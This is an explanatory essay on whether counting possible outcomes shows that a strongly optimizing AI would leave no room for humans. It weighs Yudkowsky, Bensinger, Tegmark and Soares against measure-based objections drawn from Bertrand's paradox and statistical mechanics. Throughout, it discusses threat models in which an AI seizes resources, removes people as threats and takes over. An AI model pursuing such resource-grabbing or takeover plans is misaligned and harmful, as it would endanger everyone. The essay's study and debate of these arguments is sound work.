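# Why strongly optimized outcomes are said to leave no room for humans, and whether counting possible outcomes can show it

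## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would cause human extinction even if nobody built it to do harm. One of their reasons is based on counting possible outcomes. The matter on and around Earth could be arranged in enormously many ways, and very few of those arrangements include living people. The researchers conclude that a process that steers the world hard toward a small, exactly specified set of arrangements will almost never produce one with living people, unless the specification includes them.

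Much of the vocabulary comes from blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2007 and 2008. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) opens with a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. For matter thrown together at random, this is hard to dispute. But a powerful AI would not act at random, and most of the disagreement is about whether counting possible arrangements still helps predict the outcome when an AI is choosing among them.

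### A burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives an example that doesn't involve AI. A person in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device can't take instructions in English, so they identify the mother with a photograph and set the pump to favor futures in which her body is farther from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air.

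The *outcome space* is the set of all ways the world could turn out, at some chosen level of detail. In this example, it is all the ways the next few minutes could go. The *target* is the part of outcome space that a process steers toward, here the futures in which the mother's body is far from the center. The wider argument also uses the *human-compatible region*, the part of outcome space in which humans are alive. Its counterpart in the example is the set of futures in which the mother lives.

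Calling any of these regions large or small also requires a *measure*, a rule that gives each part of outcome space a weight. The *uniform measure* gives equal weight to every fully detailed arrangement of matter. Most arrangements of the mother's atoms are not a person, so under this measure she is alive in hardly any of the futures where those atoms are just outside the door. The *default measure* instead weights futures by how likely they are to follow from the present situation without the device. Under this measure she is much more likely to be alive just outside the door, because fire crews do carry people out alive.

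The pump works within the laws of physics and breaks down if the wish is too improbable, so it doesn't treat all arrangements as equal. It still kills her because the setting favors more distance without limit. Forbidding explosions doesn't fix the wish. In Yudkowsky's next version, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the post because readers had taken it as a claim that machines would fail to understand human values. His point was about how much one has to get a machine to *want*. Likewise, in the argument below, a target mentions humans if the condition that defines it refers to them, regardless of how much the AI knows about humans.

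### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to put a number on how strongly a process steers. Take the process's ranking of outcomes and find the outcome it reached. Add up the measure of everything that ranks at least as high, and divide by the measure of the whole space. The result is the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Because these chances get very small, Yudkowsky converts them to bits with a base-2 logarithm:

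**OP(x) = −log₂ [ μ(outcomes that rank at least as high as x) ÷ μ(all outcomes) ]**

Here x is the outcome reached and μ is the measure. Every extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are as good or better.

Suppose there are eight outcomes of equal weight and the process reaches the second best. Two outcomes are at least that good, counting the one reached, so the share is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits. Reaching the best would score 3 bits and reaching the worst would score 0. A blind draw from the eight averages slightly more than 1 bit, so a low score is not evidence of steering. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, since the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 is 19.93. Real artifacts score far higher. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a car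 of any kind.

The formula requires a choice of μ but doesn't specify which one. Yudkowsky suggests plain counting where the outcomes form a finite list. But the same post also interprets the result as how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, which requires weighting outcomes by their likelihood. The two readings agree only if every outcome would be equally likely without an optimizer. In the earlier example, reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 1 bit if one of the top two would have come about half the time anyway. It counts as 10 bits if that would have happened once in 1,024 times, even though the outcome and the ranking are the same.

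*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adopts the likelihood reading and assumes a default distribution. One reader objected in the comments that finding this distribution is then the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the formula can reflect this only if one already knows it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also takes its probability distribution as given. It defines an optimizer as a function of an amount of power, a target value function and a prior distribution over states of the world. At zero power the function returns the prior unchanged, and as power grows without limit the expected value of the target approaches its maximum.

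### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. The human-compatible region is a tiny share of outcome space.
2. Strong optimization lands the world in a tiny target.
3. If a target does not mention humans, its position in outcome space has nothing to do with them.
4. Therefore such a target almost never overlaps the human-compatible region, and humans do not survive.

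This numbered argument is a reconstruction. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a standard version of the wider case for AI catastrophe with explicit premises. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, answered that people's actual reasons are a judgment of probability built from many lines of evidence, rather than "a crisp deductive argument". Numbering the premises is still useful because it shows which ones the conclusion depends on most.

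Premise 2 is close to true by definition. A process that exerts 100 bits of optimization power has, by the formula, landed in a region that takes up about one part in 10³⁰ of the space, whichever measure is used. More power means a smaller target, which is less likely to include any outcome with living humans. But the probability that humans survive stays the same if the target falls on outcomes at random and the process is equally likely to end up anywhere inside it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted outcomes, ten of them with living humans. A target that covers five outcomes has about a 5% chance of including any of the ten, and one that covers 500 has about a 99.9% chance, but the probability of survival is 1% in both cases. That 1% comes entirely from the share in premise 1 and the random placement that premise 3 permits, and the dispute is over those two premises.

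Premise 1 lacks a measure, meaning a rule for how much each possible outcome counts. The premise is plainly true if every arrangement of matter counts equally, but much less clearly true if outcomes count according to how likely they are from today's starting point, a planet with billions of people on it.

Premise 3 moves from "does not mention humans" to "has nothing to do with humans", a step that can make the outlook for humans seem either worse or better than it is. An instruction to build a bridge and leave everything else on Earth as it is never mentions people, yet people survive it. But if almost any goal can be better achieved with more matter and energy, targets that omit humans will tend to lie away from the human-compatible region, which is worse for humans than random placement.

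The argument also depends on whether the targets of real AI systems would omit humans. A small region of possible outcomes is not hard to hit if something aims at it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but powered flight is common because engineers were trying to fly. Natural selection also produced wings more than once, without an engineer. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend the argument, accept this logic. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that an AI that specifically cared about human welfare would be a different matter. Their claim covers preferences that are "not actually about us". Counting arrangements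 can't show whether training would produce any other kind, because that depends on how machine learning works.

### Outcomes, plans and goals

Writers on this subject count different things, often without noting the change. The physicist Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, considers arrangements of particles, which are *outcomes*. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), also by Bensinger, considers a random draw from the space of *plans*, the sequences of actions that lead to an outcome. A third version counts the *goals* an agent might have. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a post critical of such reasoning, describes it as the argument that a superintelligent AI will land somewhere in a vast space of possible goals, only a tiny corner of which is compatible with human survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also considers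 goals, using a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which assigns every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it.

A share counted correctly in one of these spaces need not hold in another. Suppose humans are alive in one of three possible outcomes, and eight of ten possible plans lead to that outcome. The share with humans alive is then one third of outcomes but four fifths of plans. For goals, the share depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a strict ranking of the three outcomes, two of the six possible goals put the outcome with humans first. If a goal is a non-empty list of acceptable outcomes, four of the seven possible goals include the outcome with humans.

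The spaces are causally connected. Training gives an AI its goals, the AI searches for plans that serve them, and the plans change the world. Someone who starts from the rarity of living humans among arrangements of matter still has to explain why that rarity would persist through training and planning. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts distinguish some of these spaces. *Optimization* treats planning as its own search, comparing legal chess moves with winning ones. *Measuring Optimization Power* says that scoring a plan requires a measure over the space of all possible plans. It also requires a utility function, because a ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles.

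### Survival and a good future

The argument is about whether humans survive, which is a weak condition. The human-compatible region therefore includes futures where humans live under permanent tyranny and futures where a few thousand of them live in something like a zoo.

It is easy to slide from this to a stronger claim. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard case for AI risk before criticizing it, and in that case goals that are "extinction-level bad" appear right beside the thought that an AI with nearly human values would create a future of almost no value. These are different failures. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, separates them under the names Surviving and Flourishing. MacAskill's own views are close to a chance of surviving this century above 80%, combined with an expected future,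 given survival, less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. (Surviving in this sense also excludes permanent disempowerment, so it asks for more than being alive.)

The claim that *good* futures are a narrow target is in some ways easier to defend. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that even among futures in which humanity survives, only a narrow range achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future. The essay weights futures by how likely they are if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones, so it doesn't depend on counting arrangements equally. But its conclusion doesn't support premise 1, because all the disappointing futures it describes have people in them.

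The burning building example also makes it easy to confuse acceptable outcomes with outcomes in which someone survives. Yudkowsky lists what else the person in the wheelchair wants: a mother who is not badly burned, not traumatized, and still in touch with family and friends. Each addition shrinks the region of acceptable outcomes but not the region in which she is alive. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two more carefully in the supplement to their book. They imagine an AI with an odd preference for human symmetry that does keep people alive, and conclude that it would clone or breed the most symmetrical ones and store them using as few resources as possible, much as factory farms keep hens. This horrible future would still count as human-compatible.

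Defenders of the argument hold that the human-compatible region is so small, and an AI's target so unlikely to refer to people, that almost every narrow target leaves humans out. Critics reply that equal weighting is the wrong measure. *What are the odds?* (2025) gives the example of a safeguard whose chance of working drops from 50% to 25% when one possibility is split into two and one of the halves is ruled out. A third group thinks that humans are in danger because a maximizing agent competes with them for resources, whatever the size of the human-compatible region. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also attributes the harm to maximizing. In that paper, a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect reward function causes catastrophe, while a tightly constrained one can improve on the present.

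## The case that almost every narrow target leaves humans out

Defenders of this argument usually combine the claim that only a small share of possible outcomes leaves room for humans with a claim about what a powerful AI would prefer. In most versions, the claim about preferences supports the prediction of human extinction more than the count of outcomes does.

### From a worthless future to an empty one

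The best-known early version of the argument, Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), is about the loss of value rather than extinction. It claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals in detail. Yudkowsky supports this by imagining otherwise human-like minds that each lack one value. A mind without boredom finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. A mind that wants the feeling of discovery, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything, lives in a pleasant delusion. A mind that places no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks more than one such omission would do this much damage, but not that every omission would.

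Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any sufficiently intelligent mind would get bored, because he sees human boredom as one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. An agent that maximizes expected utility (its average score over the possible results of an action) explores only as long as exploring raises its expected utility, then repeats the best option it has found. He expects the vast majority of possible maximizers to behave this way, which is a claim about the space of goals. His main argument, though, is that valuable things exist because something that values them acts to bring them about, so if human values lose all influence, no cause remains that would produce what humans value. This supports premise 3, the step from "does not mention humans" to "has nothing to do with humans", without depending on how many arrangements of matter contain people.

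A future without humans could be excellent by Yudkowsky's standard. He would be happy with a galactic civilization of beings who look nothing like people and trade goods that no human could imagine. Humans could also survive in a future that has almost none of the value it could have had. If an AI turned every star system in the galaxy except ours into paperclips, nobody would die, but humanity would lose nearly everything it might have used, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. Yudkowsky and Soares separate this loss from human extinction in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would regard humanity keeping only a billionth of the universe as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, but they set that aside to ask whether an AI would keep any happy humans at all.

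The step from a worthless future to human extinction therefore needs three more premises. The AI has to control the matter that people live on, its goal has to give it a use for all of that matter, and the goal has to give people too little weight for the AI to spare them. *Value is Fragile* introduces the second premise through its main example, a universe "tiled with paperclips", since tiling would use all the matter. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would have a goal that reflects human morals just as little, but it would have no use for most of the Earth, at least as material for paperclips.

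The premise about weight looks doubtful in some of Yudkowsky's own cases. He and Soares retell the boredom example as a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever, and presumably somebody is living that day. They don't expect this outcome, because engineers who could instill everything except a love of novelty could almost surely also stop the AI from acting before their work was finished. They also don't think anyone would have to list human values one by one, since an AI could in principle want to do what people mean, but they doubt developers could produce such an AI with today's training methods.

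### Rare arrangements and best arrangements

Tegmark comes closer to predicting extinction, and makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the vast majority of possible arrangements of the universe's particles contain no stars, planets or people. The second is that humans exist by chance and are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. Tegmark infers from the second claim that a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it better by eliminating humans.

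Tegmark uses the volume claim, premise 1, to explain why a good goal for an AI is hard to specify. A "goodness" function for an AI to maximize would have to assign a value to more than a googolplex of arrangements (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and people have no experience that would help them judge most of these. He doesn't use the claim to predict which arrangement an AI would choose.

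The share of possible arrangements that contain people doesn't determine whether an AI would choose one that does. Suppose an AI picks whichever of ten possible arrangements scores highest under its goal. If only one contains people but that one scores highest, people survive. If nine contain people and score 99 points each, but the empty one scores 100, the AI picks the empty one and people die.

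The rarity of arrangements that contain people would support the optimality claim if goals ranked arrangements at random, because the chance that the top-ranked one contained people would then equal the share of all arrangements that do. But the physical goals that Tegmark lists don't rank arrangements at random. They include the universe's computing capacity, an AI's ability to predict the future, and the total amount of consciousness under a theory that equates it with integrated information. Each ranks arrangements by particular physical features, so where arrangements with people rank depends on whether people have those features. The optimality claim is plausible for computing capacity, because it would be surprising if a human body were the best computer anyone could make from its atoms.

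Tegmark's list also includes an exception, the fraction of all matter in the form of a particular organism, "say humans or E-Coli". Maximizing the human fraction would pack the universe with human bodies. Few people would want that future, and the goal wouldn't specifically protect anyone alive today, but its optimal solution would include humans. Tegmark's claim about every well-defined problem is therefore too strong, and a claim about almost every one is easier to defend.

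The four-step argument assumes goals that don't refer to humans, but Tegmark also gives a reason to expect them. Suppose programmers told an AI to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven. It might begin by encouraging church attendance, then learn enough about the brain to conclude that souls don't exist. Tegmark thinks any goal stated in human terms, such as making life meaningful, could become undefined in the same way, and that only goals in purely physical terms are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI gets smarter. But a goal can stay well defined without that guarantee, and "keep these people alive" seems much less likely to become undefined than "save their souls". Tegmark also doubts that an AI would keep its original goals as it grew more intelligent, since people use contraception even though evolution shaped them to reproduce. If he is right, an AI that starts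 with a physical goal might not keep that one either.

The last step, from humans not being optimal to humans being eliminated, depends on how the AI chooses. Tegmark writes that the AI "will be able to improve its goal attainment" by removing humans. Predicting that it will actually remove them requires assuming that it takes every available improvement, however small.

### A random plan that works

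Bensinger's version, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, is about plans. Imagine all the plans that someone could write down in an existing formal language, weighted by length so that shorter plans count for more. Draw one at random, knowing only that it would achieve something extremely hard if somebody carried it out. Bensinger's example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. He thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and gives three reasons:

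- A task this hard usually requires so much new knowledge and technology that whoever completes it can also do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes potential threats, almost regardless of what it is for. This is instrumental convergence.
- People are both a resource and a threat. An AI could use their bodies, food, water, air and sunlight for something else, and people could build a rival superintelligence.

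Bensinger describes what a hard task requires, which additions make a plan more likely to work, and why those additions would harm people, but he doesn't count plans. He mentions a quantity only in his conclusion, that the danger holds for "the vast majority" of plans that reach a sufficiently difficult result. He also doesn't use Premise 1, since he says nothing about what share of arrangements contain people.

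A commenter on Bensinger's post questioned whether the reasons support that conclusion. The commenter guessed that the missing step is that if lethal plans are more robust, more of their minor variations will succeed, so they will make up more of the successful plans. But a complete plan for taking over the world may be longer than a modest plan, and the weighting penalizes length.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a plan's weight halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose also that 90% of the variations on a takeover plan succeed, against 10% of the variations on a modest plan, and that each has equally many variations. If the takeover plan is 2 bits longer, the chance that a randomly drawn successful plan is a takeover is:

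**(0.9 × 1/4) ÷ (0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 69%**

If it is 10 bits longer, the 1/4 becomes 1/1,024 and the chance falls to just under 1%. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text. Under this weighting, being nine times as likely to succeed offsets only about three bits of extra length, so nobody can tell whether lethal plans dominate without knowing how long they are.

The dangerous plans might turn out to be the shorter ones. Another commenter thought Bensinger's claim was probably true, because a short plan for a hard task might consist of running a small program that creates an extremely capable AI, then following the program's output. The commenter called the argument "mostly circular" because the random plan is dangerous only in that it contains a dangerous AI. The commenter also expected such a plan to end in a takeover, but not necessarily in everyone's death. Bensinger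 replied that creating an AI just adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. He still saw the core problem as the fact that most short plans that succeed at hard enough tasks kill people. This answers the charge of circularity, but he repeats the claim about most plans without deriving it.

The commenter who raised the problem of length also thought the argument for danger relied on an unstated assumption that the AI maximizes its chance of success. An AI might instead search through plans and take the first that seems good enough. Whether that plan was dangerous would then depend on which kinds of plan the AI tended to find first, which is an empirical question.

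Bensinger expects current machine learning to produce systems that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people feel safe around plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, and that neither will be true of advanced AI's plans. Quintin Pope, a critic of the argument, responded in the comments that one can describe any process that generates plans as random sampling with some weighting, so a prediction of doom needs specific claims about the weighting and how it differs from the one that human learning produces. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts bad outcomes from the space of plans has to take a stance on how AIs will tend to select plans. It doesn't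 claim that they will select safe ones.

Another of Bensinger's footnotes does contain a pure volume argument. It quotes Aryeh Englander asking Yudkowsky how he can be so confident of disaster. Yudkowsky answers that the less we trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in "a randomized configuration", and almost none of those configurations have humans in them. He calls this an intuition pump rather than a fully valid argument.

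Englander replied that uncertainty about which theory is right should include the possibility that the optimists are right. Suppose someone gives 50% to a theory on which humans have an 80% chance of surviving, and for the other 50% assumes a random arrangement with no humans. The overall chance of survival is then 40%. It falls to almost nothing only for someone who trusts no theory at all, not even the ordinary expectation that a planet with billions of people will still have people next year. Yudkowsky compared the optimists to people with many theories of why a flying machine should fly easily. If there are basic obstacles to stable flight, adding more theories won't make it fly. This is a fair point if there is good reason to believe in the obstacles, but the argument then depends on that reason and not on ignorance.

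### What an AI would rather make

The fifth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Its Favorite Things", makes both a counting argument and a claim about optimality. It opens with a parable about intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most evolved species wouldn't choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home, because "there are just a lot of other ways to be". They compare this prediction to expecting a lottery ticket to lose. They write that, in the same way, most powerful AIs built with anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people.

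In *iabied misc discussion thread* (2025), an online discussion of the book, one commenter quotes this passage and calls it a classic counting argument. The commenter grants that narrow targets are easier to miss, so the count gives some reason to worry that developers will miss, but not enough to conclude that they will. Unlike people who buy lottery tickets, developers have at least some influence on the result.

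Yudkowsky and Soares try to close this gap elsewhere in the book. They summarize the argument in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a supplement about the fictional AI in the book's second part. They argue in Chapter 4 that an AI's preferences will be strange and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and in Chapter 5 that small differences are enough for the AI to prefer a world without people. The count and the assumption that an AI's target won't refer to humans therefore both depend on a separate argument about training.

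The title "Its Favorite Things" suggests a stronger argument than the lottery. In this argument, an AI would leave people out if it liked something else more and could make that instead, even if it didn't dislike them. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book's online guide to the chapter, lists two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

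Yudkowsky and Soares use the efficiency point against the hope that some appealing goal would protect humanity as a side effect. Their example is Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things. They think Elon Musk's company xAI makes the same mistake in hoping that an AI devoted to truth would keep people around because people produce truths. They suggest picking any concrete measure of simplicity, truth or symmetry and asking what would maximize it. The atoms that make up humans could almost always score higher in some other arrangement. Even an unusual notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly wouldn't be enough, because it would have to rank them first, and such a notion is much harder to find.

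The AI's abilities also matter. Farmers keep cows because nobody can yet make beef more cheaply without them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect far fewer cows once somebody can. Similarly, people might be useful to an AI only until it can build better replacements. If so, human survival becomes less likely as the AI grows more powerful, which random placement of the target doesn't explain.

The efficiency point doesn't depend on premise 1, but it requires a strong form of premise 3, in which targets that omit humans lie systematically away from them. It also requires the AI to be a maximizer. Yudkowsky and Soares write that for people to flourish, they must be "part of the AI's most preferred reachable outcome". An outcome can have many parts, so people can be a poor use of matter in general and still be present in the AI's best outcome, for example if more matter stops being useful for its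 goal before it has used theirs. The argument rules this out only if the AI gains more than it loses by replacing or removing people, wherever they are.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up a billion preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on that one. They doubt that AIs acquire preferences this easily. If one did, they would expect its other preferences to distort the one about people, much as people who love nature might still edit out its agonizing parasites. The phrase can also be read in many ways, and they describe seven things such an AI might do. For example, it might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. It might also digitize everyone's brains to save matter.

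In the other four, people clearly stay alive. The AI isolates them from one another so that they can't kill each other, satisfies their cruel wishes along with their kind ones, holds them forever to the values of the 2020s, or steers their development to suit its own tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and expect that no AI would care about people even this much. But the examples support the claim that a *good* future is a narrow target much better than the claim that survival is one. They describe what might happen if an AI cared about people slightly and in the wrong way, and in most of them people survive.

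## The case that equal weighting of outcomes is the wrong measure

Critics of the argument mostly accept that living people are rare among the possible arrangements of matter, but they deny that anyone can infer from this how likely people are to survive. Turning a share of outcomes into a probability requires another rule, the *principle of indifference*, which holds roughly that two events are equally probable if we have no reason to favor one over the other (Shackel, 2024, *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*).

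Equal weighting gives different answers depending on how the outcomes are listed, even when the evidence about AI is the same. If the list has two entries, "people survive" and "people don't", the probability of survival is 1/2. If the first entry is split into three (people run the world, people live under an AI's control, or a few thousand of them live in something like a zoo), survival has three of the four entries and its probability rises to 3/4. If the list contains every arrangement of particles, the probability is close to zero because, as Tegmark points out, the vast majority of arrangements contain no people.

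Counting outcomes at the finest level of detail requires a finest list, such as the six faces of a die. Classical physics has no such list because a particle's position varies continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements and nobody can count them one by one. Someone has to decide how much weight each range of positions gets, so a defender of equal weighting can't fix the crude short lists just by counting in finer detail.

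### Bertrand's chord problem

In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how much can depend on that decision. Take a circle of radius 1 with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners on the circle. Then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). How likely is it to be longer than one of the triangle's sides? Each side is √3 long and passes within 1/2 of the center. Bertrand gave three answers:

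1. Pick both endpoints at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.
2. Pick a radius at random, pick a point at random along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than 1/2 from the center. That is true of half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
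3. Pick a point at random inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different quantities. A chord's length depends only on its distance from the center. Picking a point along a radius gives equal weight to equal ranges of that distance. Picking a point inside the circle gives equal weight to equal areas, and because more of the area is far from the center, short chords come up more often. *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) traces the paradox to the fact that a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates usually isn't uniform in another.

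The principle of indifference doesn't settle which coordinates to use. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) shows that it requires only that turning the circle leave the probabilities unchanged. All of Bertrand's methods meet this requirement, but so do many others. Always drawing a diameter in a random direction makes the probability 1, and always drawing a very short chord in a random direction makes it 0. The book proves that every number from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle.

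The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that Bertrand's problem has a single answer, 1/2. He reasoned that because the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, neither should affect the result. But Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries that Jaynes used.

Another proposal is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one that fits the known facts. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that this handles the chord problem no better. Entropy has its own version of the difficulty, because for continuous quantities it depends on the coordinates. If a length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter, its entropy is 0 bits in meters, about 6.6 bits in centimeters and about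 −10 bits in kilometers. In the comments on *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, a post about how to define an optimizer, one of its writers raised this problem after a reader suggested using entropy to measure how narrow an optimizer's target is.

The chord problem has an answer once someone specifies how the chord is drawn. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference, provided people apply it where the randomness really occurs. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton similarly argues that each face of a die has an equal chance because dice are perfect cubes and people roll them hard. *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded* (2015) works backward, using a sample of chords to infer which method produced them and then predicting the lengths of further chords.

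The 2026 post on counting arguments in AI safety applies all this to AI risk. Future AIs will have minds too complex to describe in full, so anyone who counts possibilities has to count something simpler, such as possible goals. The post compares this choice to a map projection. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa has about 14 times the area. The post's author concludes that a share of the possibilities means little unless we know what process selects among them, and is skeptical of confident predictions in either direction. The objection therefore removes the basis for a near-zero estimate of human survival, but it doesn't show that people would survive or settle whether the real process is dangerous.

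### Where equal weighting works

Defenders have a better precedent in physics, where giving equal weight to arrangements of particles helps explain why gases spread out and coffee cools.

A complete description of a gas lists the position and momentum of every particle, which takes six numbers per particle. The whole list can be treated as one point in *phase space*, a space with six dimensions per particle. The volume of a region of phase space measures how much room there is for exact states of a certain kind, such as those in which the gas fills only the left half of its box.

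In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Goldstein explains why these volumes differ so much. Letting the particles use the whole box instead of one half doubles the volume once for each particle. With 10 particles, 1 in 1,024 states has every particle on the left. With 100 particles, the fraction is about 1 in 10³⁰. With 10²⁰ particles, still a small amount of gas, it is 1 in a number with about 30 billion billion digits.

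For the same reason, evenly spread states become the vast majority as the number of particles grows. Among 100 particles, between 49% and 51% are in the left half in about 24% of states. For 10,000 particles, this is true of about 96% of states, and for a million, fewer than 1 in 10⁸⁸ states are exceptions. A gas that has settled into this even spread and no longer changes at any noticeable scale is in *thermal equilibrium*. *Thermalization and prethermalization in isolated quantum systems* (2017) characterizes equilibrium as a property shared by the overwhelming majority of exact states at a given energy.

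Equal weighting has a justification here that it lacks in the chord problem. Goldstein says a measure of what is typical should be natural, related to how the system moves, and one that people could have agreed on before they considered what needed explaining. Phase-space volume qualifies because the laws of motion preserve it. As a set of states moves forward in time, it changes shape but keeps the same volume.

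People are very far from equilibrium, so premise 1 is correct if it refers to phase-space volume. But a paperclip factory and any working AI are also far from equilibrium. Nearly all of phase space consists of featureless mixtures with no people or machines. To learn whether an AI's world would include people, one would have to compare different kinds of non-equilibrium state, and the enormous volume of equilibrium states doesn't help with that.

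### The long run and the next century

Phase-space volume can also describe how a system divides its time. If a gas eventually passes through every state available to it, over a long enough period the share of time it spends in each region equals that region's share of the volume. Goldstein estimates that this takes a gas of 10²⁰ particles at least 10^(10²⁰) seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

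Physicists also use volume to predict the near future, but only within a much smaller region. They take the exact states that match how the system looks now, weight those equally, and work out what most of them lead to. For a gas that starts in one half of a box, most lead to an even spread within moments. For the Earth, most lead to a planet that still has oceans, forests and billions of people next year. This weighting is close to the default measure, and it comes from the same physics that makes the equilibrium region so large.

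The Earth can stay out of equilibrium because it exchanges energy with its surroundings. As Goldstein notes, it absorbs high-energy light from the Sun and radiates the energy into space as many more low-energy photons, roughly 20 for each one that arrives. This flow lets order persist and even increase locally without violating the second law of thermodynamics.

The size of the equilibrium region doesn't by itself determine whether or how fast a system reaches it. *Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium* (2015) observes that some writers seem to argue that systems approach equilibrium simply because the equilibrium region fills nearly all of phase space. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gas that starts in one half of a box would stay there if its particles never moved, however large the equilibrium region was.

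Goldstein, Hara and Tasaki (2014), in *Extremely quick thermalization in a macroscopic quantum system*, show that a uniform random choice can be badly misleading. They studied an abstract quantum system in which only a small part of the space of states is out of equilibrium, and they chose that part uniformly at random. They proved that, with probability close to one, the system reaches equilibrium in about 10⁻¹³ seconds at room temperature from any starting state. This would mean that a hot cup of coffee stops being hot within a microsecond.

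Because the proof is rigorous but its prediction is absurd, the researchers conclude that real non-equilibrium states are not typical of a random choice. They suspect this is because people define these states through large-scale quantities that add up over small regions, and because particles mostly affect others nearby. In earlier work, they had constructed artificial cases in which the system takes longer than the age of the universe to settle, even though equilibrium dominates the space in those cases too. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) likewise attributes the gap between real and "typical" behavior to real non-equilibrium states not being picked at random.

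Real AIs could similarly differ from a process that picks outcomes at random. An AI's designers, its training data and its starting position on an inhabited planet could all make some outcomes more likely than others, though the favored outcomes could be worse for people as well as better.

### A measure that rules out the present

Weighting all outcomes equally gives the wrong answer about worlds without powerful AI. In the comments on *Every system is equivalent to some utility maximizer*, one reader pointed out that the vast majority of planet-sized arrangements of atoms are hostile to life, "but here we are". The reader thought people should judge threats such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI by the possible futures of our actual planet.

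Goldstein cites the physicist Roger Penrose's estimate that the universe began in a region occupying one part in 10^(10¹²³) of its phase space. Anyone who trusted the uniform measure would have ruled out that beginning and everything that followed.

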